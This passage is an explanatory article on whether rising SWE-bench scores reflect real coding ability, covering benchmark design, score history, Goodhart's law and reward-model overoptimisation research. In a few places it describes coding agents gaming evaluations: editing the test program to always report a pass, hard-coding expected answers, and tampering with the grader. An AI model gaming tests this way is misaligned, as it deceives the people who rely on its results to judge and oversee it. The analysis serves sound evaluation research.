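# Coding-agent benchmarks and Goodhart's law: what rising SWE-bench scores show about real engineering ability

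## How issue-resolution benchmarks work and how their scores rose

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems repair existing software. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The AI system gets the report and the code and writes a change, which must pass automated tests that the system has not seen. When the benchmark came out in October 2023, the best model passed about 2% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best systems passed about 81% of a vetted subset.

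Critics see the rise in scores as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to push it up. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a task contains, how the tests judge a solution, and who chose the tasks. SWE-bench and its successors are issue-resolution benchmarks, in which an agent gets a code repository and a written issue and must produce a code change that fixes the issue.

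### Repositories, agents and scaffolds

A repository holds a software project's files and a record of every past change. Its maintainers decide which changes go in. A person who finds a fault describes it in an issue. To fix it, a contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers add the edit to the project. The maintainers read it, often ask for changes, and merge it if they are satisfied. A careful contributor also adds unit tests, small programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and check the result. The tests stay in the repository, so they also catch later edits that break old behaviour.

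An agent is a language model working in a loop. It issues a command, such as searching for a file or running a program, reads the output, and chooses the next command. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software around it, called a scaffold, to carry out the commands and return the results. The research group Epoch AI describes a fairly plain scaffold in *SWE-bench Verified*, the page documenting its own runs. The model takes one action per turn, using a command line and two file-editing tools, and after each turn the scaffold reports how much of the model's text budget remains. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the repository's history after the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

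### One task from start to finish

The task django\_\_django-11099 is about as small as they come. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and it includes two validators that decide whether a username is acceptable, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any script. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a report on Django's bug tracker, pointed out that both validators accept a username with an invisible line break at the end. Both used this pattern:

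`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The pattern matches the start of the text, then one or more letters, digits, underscores or listed signs, then the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, since `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text.

That report is the issue text. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) reprints it with Grosse's suggested fix still included. The agent gets this text and the version of Django from before the repair. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, identifies that version by a code beginning d26b242 and lists two places to change, both in `validators.py`.

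Johnson and Helm also had a language model summarise the logs of two agents on this task. One agent first searched a folder that did not exist, then found the file and put Grosse's pattern on lines 10 and 20. It wrote three scripts to check its work. Two crashed because the agent had not configured Django's settings. The third tested only the patterns and showed that they rejected the line break. The agent submitted its fix without running Django's existing tests and left all three scripts in the repository. The other agent compared the old and new patterns on sample usernames, made the same two edits, ran Django's 494 authentication tests, and left no extra files in the repository.

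The benchmark grades a fix by running hidden tests, which include those from the original human pull request and older ones from the same project. They fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The source archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, has versions of this task's test file, *test_validators.py*, with and without the new test cases. The version for Django 1.11.29, an older release line, tries nine bad usernames, none ending in a line break, on the two validators. The version for the later release 4.2.27 adds the name "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, once for each validator, and requires an error. The old pattern accepts that name, so no error appears and the test fails. With `\Z` in place, the error appears and the test passes.

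Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the fix, and check that it hasn't broken existing behavior. The same file checks, for example, that Django still rejects "godzilla" as too common a password. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the grader runs only the tests in files that the original pull request's tests touched. The second agent ran 494 tests, more than the benchmark requires.

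Both agents' edits reject the line break and leave other behavior unchanged, so both should count as resolved under the benchmark's rules. Neither matches the reference fix, the human-written change that closed the issue. During review, someone noted that the tests did not cover a line break at the *start* of a username. The contributor found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting and went back to `^`, keeping only the `\Z`. The hidden tests do not distinguish between the two versions, nor should they, since the behavior is the same. They also do not check for the first agent's three leftover scripts, which a maintainer would probably want removed.

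The score is then simple arithmetic:

resolution rate = 100 × (tasks on which the agent's change passes every hidden test) ÷ (all tasks)

There is no partial credit. A change that passes fifty tests and fails one counts the same as an empty file.

### How SWE-bench, Verified and Pro came about

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench dataset almost entirely automatically. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded every case where no test went from failing to passing, or where the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the reference fix changes about 33 of them. SWE-bench Lite is a subset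 of 300 more self-contained tasks.

The weakness of this method is that contributors wrote the tests to check their own solutions, not for a benchmark, so the tests may require things that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the scikit-learn library whose tests require a warning with exact wording that contributors settled on only while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of guessing that wording.

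OpenAI, working with the SWE-bench team, hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions, how vague the issue was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. It then built SWE-bench Verified, released on 13 August 2024, from 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as it could and choosing the others at random.

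Verified is cleaner than the original SWE-bench, but it is also narrow. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Brand and Denain found that nearly half the tasks come from Django alone and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They read a high score as strong evidence that a system can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on its own. That is a real skill, but software engineering involves much more.

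The data company Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be a harder benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) objected that 161 of the Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, as the Django username task does, and they excluded such trivial edits. The reference fixes in their benchmark average 107 lines across 4.1 files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and are split into three parts: 731 public tasks, 858 that Scale AI holds back to check later for overfitting, and 276 from private code that it bought from startups. For the first two parts, the team chose only projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on them.

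Pro also gives the agent a more detailed description of the task. Human writers reworked each issue, added a list of requirements based on what the tests check, and where necessary named the functions that the tests use. This removes much of the guesswork in the original benchmark. Pro therefore measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification, whereas an engineer with an ordinary bug report first has to work out what the reporter wants.

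### The scores, 2023 to 2026

The record of SWE-bench scores comes from four sources. The SWE-bench website gives the result of SWE-agent, the first agent built for the benchmark. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) covers every entry on the public Lite and Verified leaderboards up to September 2025. Two OpenAI posts, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, give the top scores since then.

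| Date | Test set | Resolution rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2, no agent) | Jimenez and colleagues |
| 2024 | SWE-bench | 12.47% (SWE-agent) | SWE-bench |
| 5 August 2024 | SWE-bench | 20% (top of leaderboard) | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | OpenAI |
| about August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% (best reported) | OpenAI |
| 18 September 2025 | Verified | 76.8% (top of leaderboard) | Martinez and Franch |
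| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% (best reported) | OpenAI |
| about September 2025 | Pro, public tasks | 23.3% (frontier models) | OpenAI |
| eight months later | Pro, public tasks | 80.3% (frontier models) | OpenAI |

Better models account for only part of the rise in the table. Claude 2 scored 1.96% in a setup where a search program picked out some files and the model had to write the change in one attempt, without running any commands. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the reference fix edits, it scored 4.8%. Scaffolds made a large difference from then on. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. As late as February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and text limits, and the scores of the models it re-ran rose significantly.

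The choice of tasks matters about as much. With the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI says the score doubled because the original contained many tasks nobody could pass. It has decent evidence for this, because scores rose within each band of difficulty, which would not happen if Verified merely had a larger share of easy tasks.

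Pro's starting score of 23.3% should also be read with caution. The revised version of Deng and colleagues' paper lists GPT-5, a model available in September 2025, at 41.8% on the public tasks. A fair part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% therefore probably came from differences in test conditions, such as limits on steps or spending. Even measured from 41.8%, the score rose nearly 40 points in well under a year. On the private startup code, the best score in the same paper was 17.8%, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of company codebases.

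The number of tasks has also varied. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477. The effect on scores is normally tiny (a tenth of a point in Epoch AI's example), but it is a reason to give little weight to a half-point lead.

### Who uses the scores

AI laboratories are the most visible users. OpenAI described the Verified score as a standard metric in announcements of frontier models, and a company launching a coding model had an obvious interest in scoring well. Firms that build products on other companies' models also compete on the leaderboard. Of the 133 Verified entries that Martinez and Franch counted, 74 came from industry and 42 from universities, and a publicly traded company had the highest score. Amazon's entries correspond to a coding assistant that programmers can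 install as a plug-in. These entries show that sellers value a good score. They are weaker evidence about buyers, because Martinez and Franch traced who submits results and did not ask customers how they choose.

The scores have also had a part in safety decisions. In August 2024, OpenAI's procedure for judging whether its models were becoming dangerous was its Preparedness Framework, under which the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests to track and forecast that ability. A score that is too low is as bad for this purpose as one that is too high, and OpenAI built Verified because it feared underestimating models.

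### OpenAI drops Verified, then Pro

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to stop as well. It cited faulty tests and contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or fixes were in the models' training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, after the public Pro score had passed 80%, OpenAI retracted that recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. Epoch AI, which called Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents in June 2025, now labels it "Flawed".

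So the company that had created one of these benchmarks and endorsed the next gave up on both within a year. To many critics this looked like Goodhart's law at work, but the charge bundles together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The scores are inflated: agents pass more tasks than their real ability to fix issues would justify.
2. Pressure to raise the scores caused the inflation. A lax test that let bad changes through from the first day would inflate scores too, with no pressure at all.
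3. Real engineering has not kept pace with the scores. This could be true even of perfectly honest scores, if fixing small, well-described issues was never what held engineers up.

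## What makes a distorted measure a case of Goodhart's law

The popular one-line version of Goodhart's law is rather vague about what causes the distortion, so people can easily apply it to any disappointing number. The cases that led to the law involve a more specific cause.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1971, when Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, the British authorities gave up direct limits on bank lending and set out to control the growth of money through interest rates. The plan relied on a statistical relationship, which Goodhart had helped to estimate, between the amount of money, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" (*Problems of Monetary Management*, 1975, reprinted 1984). Broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than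 incomes and interest rates could explain. Once the limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by paying much higher interest. At times it was arguably profitable to take out a loan and deposit the money in a bank, which raised the total without financing any other activity. Critics blamed lax policy for the surge, while Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime.

The episode was interesting because narrow money, which the Bank had not picked as its main guide, kept its old relationship with incomes and interest rates. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls a similar pattern abroad. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have upset anyone's forecasts, but the worst breakdowns came in whichever total a country had targeted. This prompted his remark at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any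 observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

The economist Robert Lucas supplied the analysis at about the same time. According to the Lucas critique, a relationship economists estimate under one policy depends on how people behave under that policy. When the policy changes, people adjust, and the old estimate no longer holds. Goodhart regards this as the core of his law but thinks the law is somewhat broader, because the authorities have incentives too. A government that has announced a target wants to report success, so it may ignore manipulation of the figure by the firms it regulates. A benchmark organiser who needs companies to keep taking part would have a similar reason to leave a loophole open.

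The American psychologist Donald Campbell probably had the idea first, in versions going back to 1969. The best-known version, from a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples is the share of crimes that a police department solves. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some committed by other people. Any false confession would improve the department's figure while the actual burglar stayed free.

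Campbell also compared two counts in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal, but it is the right kind of comparison because it separates how easy a number is to falsify from how much anyone gains by falsifying it.

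The wording that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's point that distortion grows as a measure is used more, and it gives no mechanism. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less as universities come to expect it of everyone. That would happen even if every student had really improved, so her wording also covers cases where nobody has distorted the measure.

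### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four variants. Each involves a proxy, which is the quantity we measure, and a target, which is the quantity we care about. For a coding benchmark, the proxy is the resolution rate and the target is real engineering ability.

| Variant | How proxy and target come apart | An invented coding-agent case |
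|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest proxy value also picks luck | A company tries 40 versions of its scaffold and launches the top scorer, which was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | More passes mean better debugging up to a point, after which only guessing the tests' exact wording earns more |
| Causal | Proxy and target share a cause, and acting on the proxy alone leaves the target where it was | A developer drills a model on the benchmark's 12 repositories, and the model gets no better at other code |
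| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy | An agent edits the test program so that it always reports a pass |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Drafting basketball players on height alone is a regressional mistake because height is only imperfectly correlated with ability, and ordinary Bayesian statistics can account for that. An extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it occurs outside the range of data anyone has collected.

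*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some merit here. In coding, "adversarial" would cover both a company that trains on leaked tests and a model that tampers with the grader when nobody at the company wants it to, and the remedies for these have little in common. Whether the regressional variant belongs under the law depends on some arithmetic.

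### The discount for luck

Suppose an agent's score is its ability plus noise. The noise averages zero and is independent of ability, and both are normally distributed. How much ability should we expect from an agent with a given score?

Split ability into a part that moves with the score and a remainder:

ability = k × score + remainder

Now choose k so that the remainder has no correlation with the score. That requires k = cov(ability, score) / var(score), where "cov" is the covariance and "var" the variance. Because the noise is independent of ability, cov(ability, score) is just var(ability), and var(score) is var(ability) + var(noise). With normal distributions, zero correlation also means independence, so the score carries no information about the remainder, and one can replace the remainder by its average. This gives

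expected ability above the mean = lead × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise))

where the lead is the agent's score minus the average score.

Suppose abilities vary among agents with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The variances are 9 and 4, so the fraction is 9/(9 + 4), or about 0.69. If an agent scores 5 points above average, the best estimate of its ability is about 3.5 points above average. The other 1.5 points are luck, which we would not expect to recur on a second test. The uncertainty in this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

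Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula along with an approximate version for small, bounded noise. They point out that if regression were the only problem, a higher proxy would always go with a higher expected target. A 10-point lead would imply about 7 points of ability, and a 20-point lead about 14. The shortfall grows in points, but the ratio stays at 0.69 however strong the selection, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the shortfall by multiplying the lead by that ratio.

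That holds only if the pressure doesn't change the variances. Suppose a company runs a single agent 40 times and publishes the best result. The ability is the same in all 40 runs, so var(ability) among them is zero, the fraction is zero, and the best run's whole lead over the average run is luck. On a leaderboard full of such entries, a given lead in score would indicate a smaller lead in ability than on one where everybody submits a single run. Because the wish to rank high would have caused this, regression does belong under Goodhart's law in that case.

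### When more pressure does harm

The constant exchange rate also depends on the error being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the same sum, measure = goal + error, but change the distribution of the error. They ask whether measure and goal still correlate among only the candidates with the highest measure, say the top 1%. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

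If the error is normally distributed, the correlation in the top group fades extremely slowly. When the error is a tenth as spread out as the goal, their rough formula predicts that trouble begins only when more than 10²¹ candidates compete for one place, which is more selective than any real selection process.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang pair an exponential error, which has a fatter tail, with a goal that can take any value between 0 and 1. Raising the cutoff on the measure then eventually removes good and bad candidates at the same rate, so the average goal value of those who remain stops improving. The remaining candidates also exceed the cutoff by the same margin on average, whatever their goal value, so the measure and the goal are uncorrelated among them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless but harmless.

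The relationship reverses when the error follows a power law, a distribution in which huge values are far more common. A weak candidate needs a bigger error than a strong one to clear the same bar, and under a power law a bigger error also tends to overshoot by more. Weak candidates therefore get a disproportionate share of the highest measures. As the bar rises, the selected candidates' average goal value first increases, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does harm.

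In that setting the harm is limited, because the worst outcome is no worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get unlimited harm only by letting the error depend on the goal, with the thickest tail for the worst candidates. But if the goal itself follows a power law, and very high goal values are more common than very large errors, stricter selection drives the correlation towards 1.

A measure that initially correlates well with the goal can still be unsafe to select on. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.99 makes it risky to select more narrowly than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 settings of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how addicted users would become. Measure and goal correlated at 0.8 overall. The setting that scored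 highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while another setting scored 56,539 on the goal. They present this toy model as suggestive only.

A resolution rate can't exceed 100%, so its error has no infinite tail. But the question of whether very large errors are easier to produce than very high ability still applies to benchmarks. A quirk in one task's tests moves the score by a fraction of a point, while a trick that passes every test could move it by tens of points. If such tricks are easier to find than skill is to build, strong selection for high scores will favor agents that use them. It is also doubtful that error is independent of ability, since a weak agent has more to gain from a trick than a strong one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that doesn't assume independence.

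Two years before El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper, Gao and colleagues had measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a language model's answers to score well on a proxy, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

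They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. When the proxy simply picks the best of n answers, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning, where the model itself learns from the proxy's scores, it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

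Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, with α roughly governing the early gains and β the damage. In the best-of-n case, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and has lost all its gains at twice that distance, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the larger samples tested it as a prediction. They attribute part of the shortfall in early gains to regression and most of β to extremal failures, as the answers drift away from the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

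Those models were from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so. Later work has mostly extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

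Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the best achievable gain and risks making results worse. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the square-root-of-a-logarithm curve closely, although a plain logarithm fits about as well for the smallest proxies.

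None of these constants applies to SWE-bench, whose grader is a fixed set of tests rather than a learned model. The concern is the shape of the curve, because proxy and gold reward rise together at first and separate later. A benchmark may well have tracked ability closely when agents scored 30%, but that would be weak evidence that it still does at 80%.

### The definition and four look-alikes

A Goodhart effect occurs when pressure to raise a proxy weakens its link to the target. The link is how much the target improves, on average, for each point the proxy gains. For coding agents, a given gain in score must come with a smaller gain in ability than it used to, and the pressure must have caused the change. Nobody has to cheat, and ability doesn't have to fall. Agents could keep getting better every year while their scores rise even faster, and that would still be a Goodhart effect if pressure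 to score well caused the difference.

Several other problems, such as a fixed gap between score and ability, make scores misleading without meeting both conditions. If lax hidden tests accept wrong fixes on 15 of every 100 tasks, an agent that really solves 30% scores 45%, and an agent that solves 60% two years later scores 75%. Both scores are 15 points too high, but the 30-point improvement is real. A fixed gap can turn into a Goodhart effect if developers train agents against those lax tests and the agents learn to produce wrong fixes that pass.

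Contamination is harder to classify because it can be accidental or deliberate. Suppose a company gathers code from all over GitHub and unknowingly takes in the fixes for 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. Its model's score rises by several points without any gain in ability. The link between score and ability has weakened, but only by accident, so this is not a Goodhart effect. If the company had noticed the overlap and kept the data because the score looked good, the same 50 fixes would have produced a Goodhart effect, and no one could tell the difference from the score alone.

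Saturation occurs when scores are so close to a test's maximum that the test can no longer distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. Suppose two agents both score 99%, but only one could also write a working database from scratch. Their scores are accurate for the tasks in the test, and a harder test would separate them. Strathern's upper second-class degrees are at least partly a case of saturation.

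Sampling noise can also produce a gap between the scores of equally good agents. Suppose two agents would each solve 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, and each is tested on its own random sample of 500. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, and that of the difference between them is about 2.5 points. One agent could easily score 81% and the other 79% by chance, and a second pair of samples might well reverse their order.

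### Four signs to look for

Companies seldom disclose how hard they tried to raise a benchmark score, so readers usually have to infer a Goodhart effect from indirect evidence. Four kinds of evidence are worth looking for, and each has an innocent explanation to rule out.

1. The proxy rises while an audit measure does not. An audit measure is a second measure of the same ability that nobody is under pressure to raise, such as a private set of fresh GitHub issues. If it used to move with the public score and then goes flat while the public score climbs, the link has probably weakened. The earlier agreement is essential. Without it, a flat audit measure may just be measuring something else, or its tasks may be too hard to register progress yet.

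2. The gap widens after people attach stakes to the proxy. Timing alone is poor evidence, since many things change at once. In Goodhart's case an oil shock arrived at much the same time. The more convincing fact was that the chosen money totals broke down worse than the neglected ones, which had been through the same shock. For coding agents the equivalent would be a famous benchmark and an obscure one with similar tasks, and the thing to check is whether the gap grew more on the famous one.

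3. Behaviour appears that helps only the score. The loans that went straight back into the banks were of this kind, and so were the burglars' false confessions. A coding agent might write a program that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer without doing the calculation. Such behaviour is hard to explain unless something rewards the score itself. But a vivid example gives no idea of how often the behaviour occurs, so it takes a count to show that it matters.

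4. The gain vanishes when someone closes the shortcut. This comes nearest to an experiment, and it also gives the size of the effect. British monetary policy provides an example in reverse. In the 1970s the Bank of England at times limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, and banks learned to move business to places where the broad money total did not count it. When the Bank lifted the limit in the summer of 1980, Goodhart and colleagues expected the hidden business to flow back and add a little over 2% to the total in a month. The total rose by nearly 5%. With a coding benchmark one can do this on purpose. Say that an agent scores 80% with a shortcut open and 74% with it closed. The drop of 6 points is the most that the shortcut can explain, since closing it may also get in the way of honest work. Cutting off the internet, for instance, stops an agent from looking up the human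 fix, but also from reading the documentation. A good check is to run a similar agent that never used the shortcut under both conditions. If its score drops by 2 points, then only about 4 of the 6 came from the shortcut.

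## Measurement distortion documented in schools, hospitals, car testing and computing

School tests provide some of the clearest evidence of Goodhart effects because researchers can give the same children a second test that nobody has prepared them for, whereas hospitals and car makers are harder to audit.

### A district that changed its maths test

In the late 1980s, a large, poor American school district published each school's median test scores, and its schools were under pressure to raise them. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one. In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) in 36 of the district's schools (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991).

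The scores are grade equivalents, in which 0.1 is one month of schooling and 3.7 is the national average for third grade in spring. For the median school, the maths scores were:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4.25 | not given | 3.83 |
| New test | not given | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The published scores fell when the test changed and recovered within four years, but pupils' scores on the old test had dropped by about four months. The old test's national averages were also seven years older than the new test's and easier to beat. After correction for this difference, the median school scored 3.7 on the old test in 1990, six months below its published score.

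Lack of effort on a test that didn't count can't explain much of the difference in scores. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving another group of children a second version of the new test a few weeks after the official one. Those scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month of schooling. The result also suggests that teachers had prepared children for this type of test rather than for the exact questions.

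A third group took a maths test that covered the same content as the new official test but included open-ended questions. Because such questions are harder, the researchers first calibrated this test in two other districts where the official test did not carry high stakes. Pupils in the pressured district still scored seven months lower on it than on the official test. The calibration had already allowed for the difference between the tests, so this is good evidence that the district's preparation caused the gap.

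The reading results were less clear. In 1990 the median school did about as well on the old reading test as on the new one. Its published reading score had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was hardly any gain that could have been inflated. But scores on the old reading test had also dropped four months since 1986, which inflation of the new scores can't explain.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes the claim that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the study by Koretz and colleagues did not identify its district or tests. The objection is fair, because nobody outside the project can check the results. The researchers had promised the district anonymity, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

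### Texas against the national test

The stakes were much higher in Texas, which published its results. Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals, and in some cases their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's TAAS gains with its gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils with no rewards or penalties attached.

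They measured gains in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, Texas fourth graders gained 0.13 to 0.15, similar to the gains nationwide. The gap between Black and white pupils shrank considerably on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

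Texas did make real progress in fourth-grade maths. Its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than in the country as a whole, though the state test showed an even larger gain. Shortly before Klein and colleagues published their report, another team at RAND, their research institute, had praised Texas for its NAEP results. That team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues asked whether the state's own test exaggerated its progress. Texas could therefore have done well by national standards and still published inflated gains, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents the two reports as in direct conflict.

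Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' average scores on the state maths test had almost no correlation (0.02) with their averages on the researchers' maths test. Among individual pupils, the correlation between these two tests was 0.46. One explanation is that some schools raised state scores in ways that had little to do with maths, but the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from them.

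They didn't establish what caused the statewide difference either. They thought narrow test preparation was a plausible explanation, because Texas released the questions every year and the next year's questions looked much the same. Teachers also reported spending a lot of class time on test preparation.

### Why effort moves to the rewarded task

Preparation can distort a score without any dishonesty. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder but also draws effort away from the others. One of the paper's main examples is a teacher whose pay depends on a test of basic skills.

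The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a teacher divides effort between drill (d), which the test measures, and reasoning (r), which it doesn't. The teacher gets some satisfaction from both, tires of both, and receives a bonus for each unit of drill:

teacher's payoff = 9d + 9r − ½d² − ½r² − ½dr + bonus × d

The term −½dr makes the tasks compete, because more effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. At the teacher's best choice, a little more of either task would add nothing to the payoff. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

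9 + bonus = d + ½r

9 = r + ½d

and therefore d = 6 + (4/3) × bonus and r = 6 − (2/3) × bonus. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that what they learn is √(d × r).

| Bonus | Drill | Reasoning | What pupils learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps pupils a little, because the teacher works more in total and still teaches a fair amount of reasoning. A large bonus ruins their education, even though the tested skill triples. Nobody cheats in either case, and the test measures drill correctly.

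Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the measurement is exact, the best bonus equals the value of one more unit of the measured task minus the value of the work that unit displaces. In the example, each extra unit of drill displaces half a unit of reasoning. The best bonus is smaller if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, and it can be negative if the displaced work is valuable enough.

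In an extreme version of the model, the worker can move effort freely between the tasks and doesn't prefer either. Any bonus for the measured task then takes all the effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing renovations on time. Punctuality is easy to check, but a bonus for it would take effort away from care and good advice, which are harder to check. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers where possible.

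Pupils can compete for a teacher's time, just as tasks can. Chicago, and later the federal government, judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. A little help could therefore get a child just below the standard over it, but probably not a child far below. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) found gains among Chicago pupils in the middle of the ability range. The weakest did no better in maths or reading, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach infer from this pattern that the position of the pass mark affects how teachers divide their time between children of different abilities. The gains in the middle may well be real, but a rising pass rate was a poor guide to how the weakest children were doing.

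### Teachers who changed the answers

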